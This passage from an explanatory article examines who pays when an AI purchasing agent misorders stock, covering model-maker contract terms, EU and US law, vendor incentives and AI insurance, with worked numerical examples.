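If the agent misread the forecast because of a fault in the LLM, the vendor might want the model's maker to pay. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is the main reasoning model for SAP's agents. Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service (2025) limit the company's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. They provide output "as is" and make the customer responsible for judging whether it suits the customer's purpose and when a person should review it. SAP may well have negotiated different terms, but a model maker is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for losses suffered by a vendor's customers.

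Suppose a faulty model costs 1,000 customers of one vendor $100,000 each, or $100 million in total. If the vendor paid the model maker $30 million in fees that year, it could recover at most 30% of the $100 million. The vendor may have almost no loss of its own to recover, because its contracts may require it to pay its customers almost nothing.

The chain normally has no contract with the model maker. It could sue for negligence, but US courts often refuse such claims when the only damage is financial. SAP's AI terms let SAP add, remove or replace AI models at any time, so the chain may not know which model processed the forecast. To find out, it would need a log that records the model's version as well as the order.

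### What regulation adds

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure, but not purchasing or stock planning, so an agent that orders strawberries is not normally high-risk. An agent that assigns warehouse jobs based on each worker's behaviour could be, because the list covers some ways of managing employees. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list. Even when they apply, they don't give a business customer a right to compensation for a bad order.

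The EU's new Product Liability Directive does deal with compensation, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive has been in force since December 2024, and national laws must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim. The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, but excludes purely financial losses and property that the owner uses only for work. The supermarket chain therefore can't use it to recover the cost of its strawberries.

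In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Such a rule could help a company that was harmed by an agent but had no contract with the developer. It is less clear whether the chain would benefit, because it chose to use the agent and so might not count as a third party. That would probably depend on how the final law defines "developer" and "third party".

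### Who has a reason to limit autonomy?

Because the chain bears most of the loss, it has a strong reason to limit what its agent can order. It is also well placed to do so, since it knows its normal sales and can easily set a cap in its ERP system. This is the best argument for the current division of losses. If vendors paid for every mistaken order, customers might set limits carelessly.

The argument is weaker for precautions that only the vendor can take. Suppose a better test of each update would cost the vendor $20,000 a year per customer and prevent a 5% annual chance of the $750,000 loss. The test would save $37,500 a year on average, so it is worth doing. But a vendor whose liability is capped at $250,000 would save only $12,500 a year in expected claims, and one that disclaims all liability would save nothing.

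The vendor also risks losing the customer. If the chain would leave after such an order, costing the vendor $300,000 in future profit, the test saves the vendor another $15,000 on average. Adding the expected claims brings the saving to $27,500, which is enough to justify the test. Without any liability, the $15,000 alone would not be enough. Liability can therefore change a vendor's decision even when it covers only a third of the loss. The model maker has a similar incentive to keep the vendor's business, but it doesn't deal directly with the chain and may never hear about the strawberry order.

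A better contract could divide losses by cause. The chain would pay for mistakes the software made within the limits the chain had set. The vendor would pay, up to a higher cap, if its software exceeded those limits or an untested update caused the error. Both companies would need reliable logs to establish the cause. A customer with little bargaining power could at least ask for advance notice of model changes.

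### What insurance covers

Ordinary business insurance often doesn't cover losses from an agent's decision. Property insurance mainly covers physical damage, such as from a warehouse fire, and doesn't usually pay for undamaged goods that a company ordered by mistake. Cyber insurance generally covers attacks and sometimes system failures, but the chain's agent was neither hacked nor out of service. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damage to other people's property. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

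A vendor can buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims from customers over faulty work. But the insurer pays only what the vendor legally owes, so the policy doesn't help a customer recover losses that its contract with the vendor excludes.

Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, offers policies for AI that performs worse than promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for claims arising from AI errors. A buyer needs to check whether such a policy covers its own losses, such as the chain's strawberries, or only claims from other companies. Insurers may also limit the total they pay for faults in one shared model.

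Insurance can give a company another reason to limit its agent. At a 5% annual chance of a $750,000 loss, an insurer would need $37,500 a year just to cover expected claims. Enforcing an order cap that limited the largest possible loss to $100,000 would reduce that figure to $5,000. An insurer that checked the cap could charge a much lower premium, and the chain could weigh the immediate saving against the cost of delayed orders.
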